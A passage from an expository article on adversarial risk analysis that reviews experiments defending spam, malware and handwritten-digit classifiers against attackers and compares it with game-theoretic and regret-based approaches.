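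The defender also had a more accurate idea of the spammer's aims than a real defender is likely to have. Its distribution for the value of a delivered message had an average of 5, which was the true value, and a standard deviation of only 0.1. Its distribution for the cost of adding a word ran from 0.4 to 0.6, centred on the true cost of 0.5.

The largest uncertainty was about what the spammer expected the filter to do. The researchers ended the regress there by assuming that the spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught was close to the defender's estimate of the chance that the message was spam, with an adjustable spread. ACRA's accuracy fell as the spread increased but stayed above 90%.

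In another test, they gave the spammer expectations that differed from the defender's assumption, and compared ACRA with a game-theoretic filter that treats the assumed expectations as exact. When the spammer's expectations were close to the assumption, the two filters did about equally well, though ACRA did worse if it allowed for too much uncertainty. When the expectations were further from the assumption, ACRA did better. Its accuracy stayed above 89% when the spammer's expectations came from the same family of distributions that ACRA used, and above 87% when the researchers added evenly distributed errors instead.

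This is good evidence that allowing for uncertainty helps when the defender's assumptions are roughly right. The errors were equally likely to go in either direction, so the defender's guess was still about right on average. A defender who has misunderstood what the attacker wants faces a different problem. For example, an attacker who sends messages to harm the filter's reputation might be glad to have legitimate mail blocked, but ACRA as tested assumes that nobody alters legitimate mail.

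### Malware and handwritten digits

ACRA needs a model of how often each combination of words occurs, which many modern classifiers do not provide. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks: A Bayesian Approach* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) removes this requirement and allows more than two classes. It presents two procedures, one used when an input arrives and one used during training. The journal version, *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (2024), presents the same two procedures.

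In the first approach, the defender draws a plausible original input and a class for it, then simulates how an attacker would change that input. If the result is close enough to the input the defender received, the defender keeps the original. The defender then runs the classifier on all the originals it kept and averages the outputs.

Gallego and colleagues tried this on harmless programs and three types of malware (trojans, adware and viruses). Each program had 76 yes-or-no features, and the attacker could change one of them. The classifier was correct 68% of the time without an attack and 52% with one. The defence raised its accuracy under attack to 66%.

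They also tried a simpler defence, which treated every input that differed in one feature as an equally likely original. Its accuracy was 52%, no better than having no defence, so the improvement came from modelling what the attacker wants, not just from averaging over similar inputs. As in the spam test, the attacker knew the classifier's probabilities, and the defender's beliefs were centred on the attacker's true values. The researchers tested the defence only against attackers who could change one feature. When the attacker could change four, the undefended classifier's accuracy fell to 42%.

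Simulating originals takes too long for images, so the second procedure simulates attacks during training instead. It resembles adversarial training, but the simulated attacks vary randomly in strength and number of steps, and include random noise. The defender also keeps several versions of the network's weights to represent an attacker who is unsure which network is in use. On handwritten digits, a small network trained this way resisted two standard gradient attacks substantially better than one given ordinary adversarial training. Both attacks are white-box, so this test was also sequential.

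None of these experiments with adversarial risk analysis used an attacker who chooses without any knowledge of the classifier, although the theory covers that case. The attackers knew more than a black-box attacker would. Real defenders also know less about their attackers than the defenders in these experiments did. It is hard to say which difference affected the results more.

### What a wrong belief can cost

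Adversarial risk analysis requires only information that a defender can have. The defender can learn something about what attackers gain and pay from police reports, prices on criminal markets and earlier attacks, and can express the remaining doubt as a probability. A Nash equilibrium cannot use such partial knowledge. With adversarial risk analysis, however, the defender loses the worst-case guarantee, because the quality of the recommended defence depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

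In the links-or-wording game, a defender who always checks links risks a large loss for a small gain. If a share t of the spam has disguised links, this strategy lets through a share 0.2 + 0.6t of all spam, which is less than at equilibrium only when t is below 4/9. At the predicted t of 0.4, the improvement is less than 3 percentage points. But a spammer who foresees the link check gets 33 points more through than at equilibrium. The defender should therefore check links every time only if the chance of facing such a spammer is below about 7%. A careful defender would include the possibility of such a spammer in π_D from the start, and might then check the wording instead.

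Mixing the two approaches does not help much here. Each 0.1 added to the equilibrium probability of a link check improves the expected result by 0.004 but worsens the worst case by 0.05. The risk might well be worth taking with a stronger prediction. If the defender had good evidence that only 10% of spam has disguised links, always checking links would let through 0.26 of spam instead of 0.467.

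A defender who has no basis for a prior over the attacker's aims can use a rule to choose one. The rule in *Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (2025) is based on regret, the difference between what a player got and what the best choice in hindsight would have given. The paper adds a fictional player who tries to maximize regret, and the resulting equilibrium determines the real players' priors.

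When the rule is applied only to the filter's choice, checking links has a regret of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 if the spammer has disguised them, and checking the wording has a regret of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 if the spammer has disguised that. The fictional player chooses disguised links with probability 4/9, which makes the defender's expected regret the same for both checks. The defender limits the expected regret to 2/9 by checking links with probability 4/9. At most 0.522 of the spam then gets through, when the links are disguised, which is worse than the cap of 7/15 but far better than 0.8. When the wording is disguised, 0.422 gets through, which is better than the cap.

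Feedback can also make the defender less dependent on a prior. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* studies a defender who updates the classifier after seeing the result of each decision. The defender can learn with very little regret, and the bound on that regret does not grow with the number of possible attacks. A mail provider gets similar feedback when users report spam that reached their inboxes, although spammers can poison these reports.
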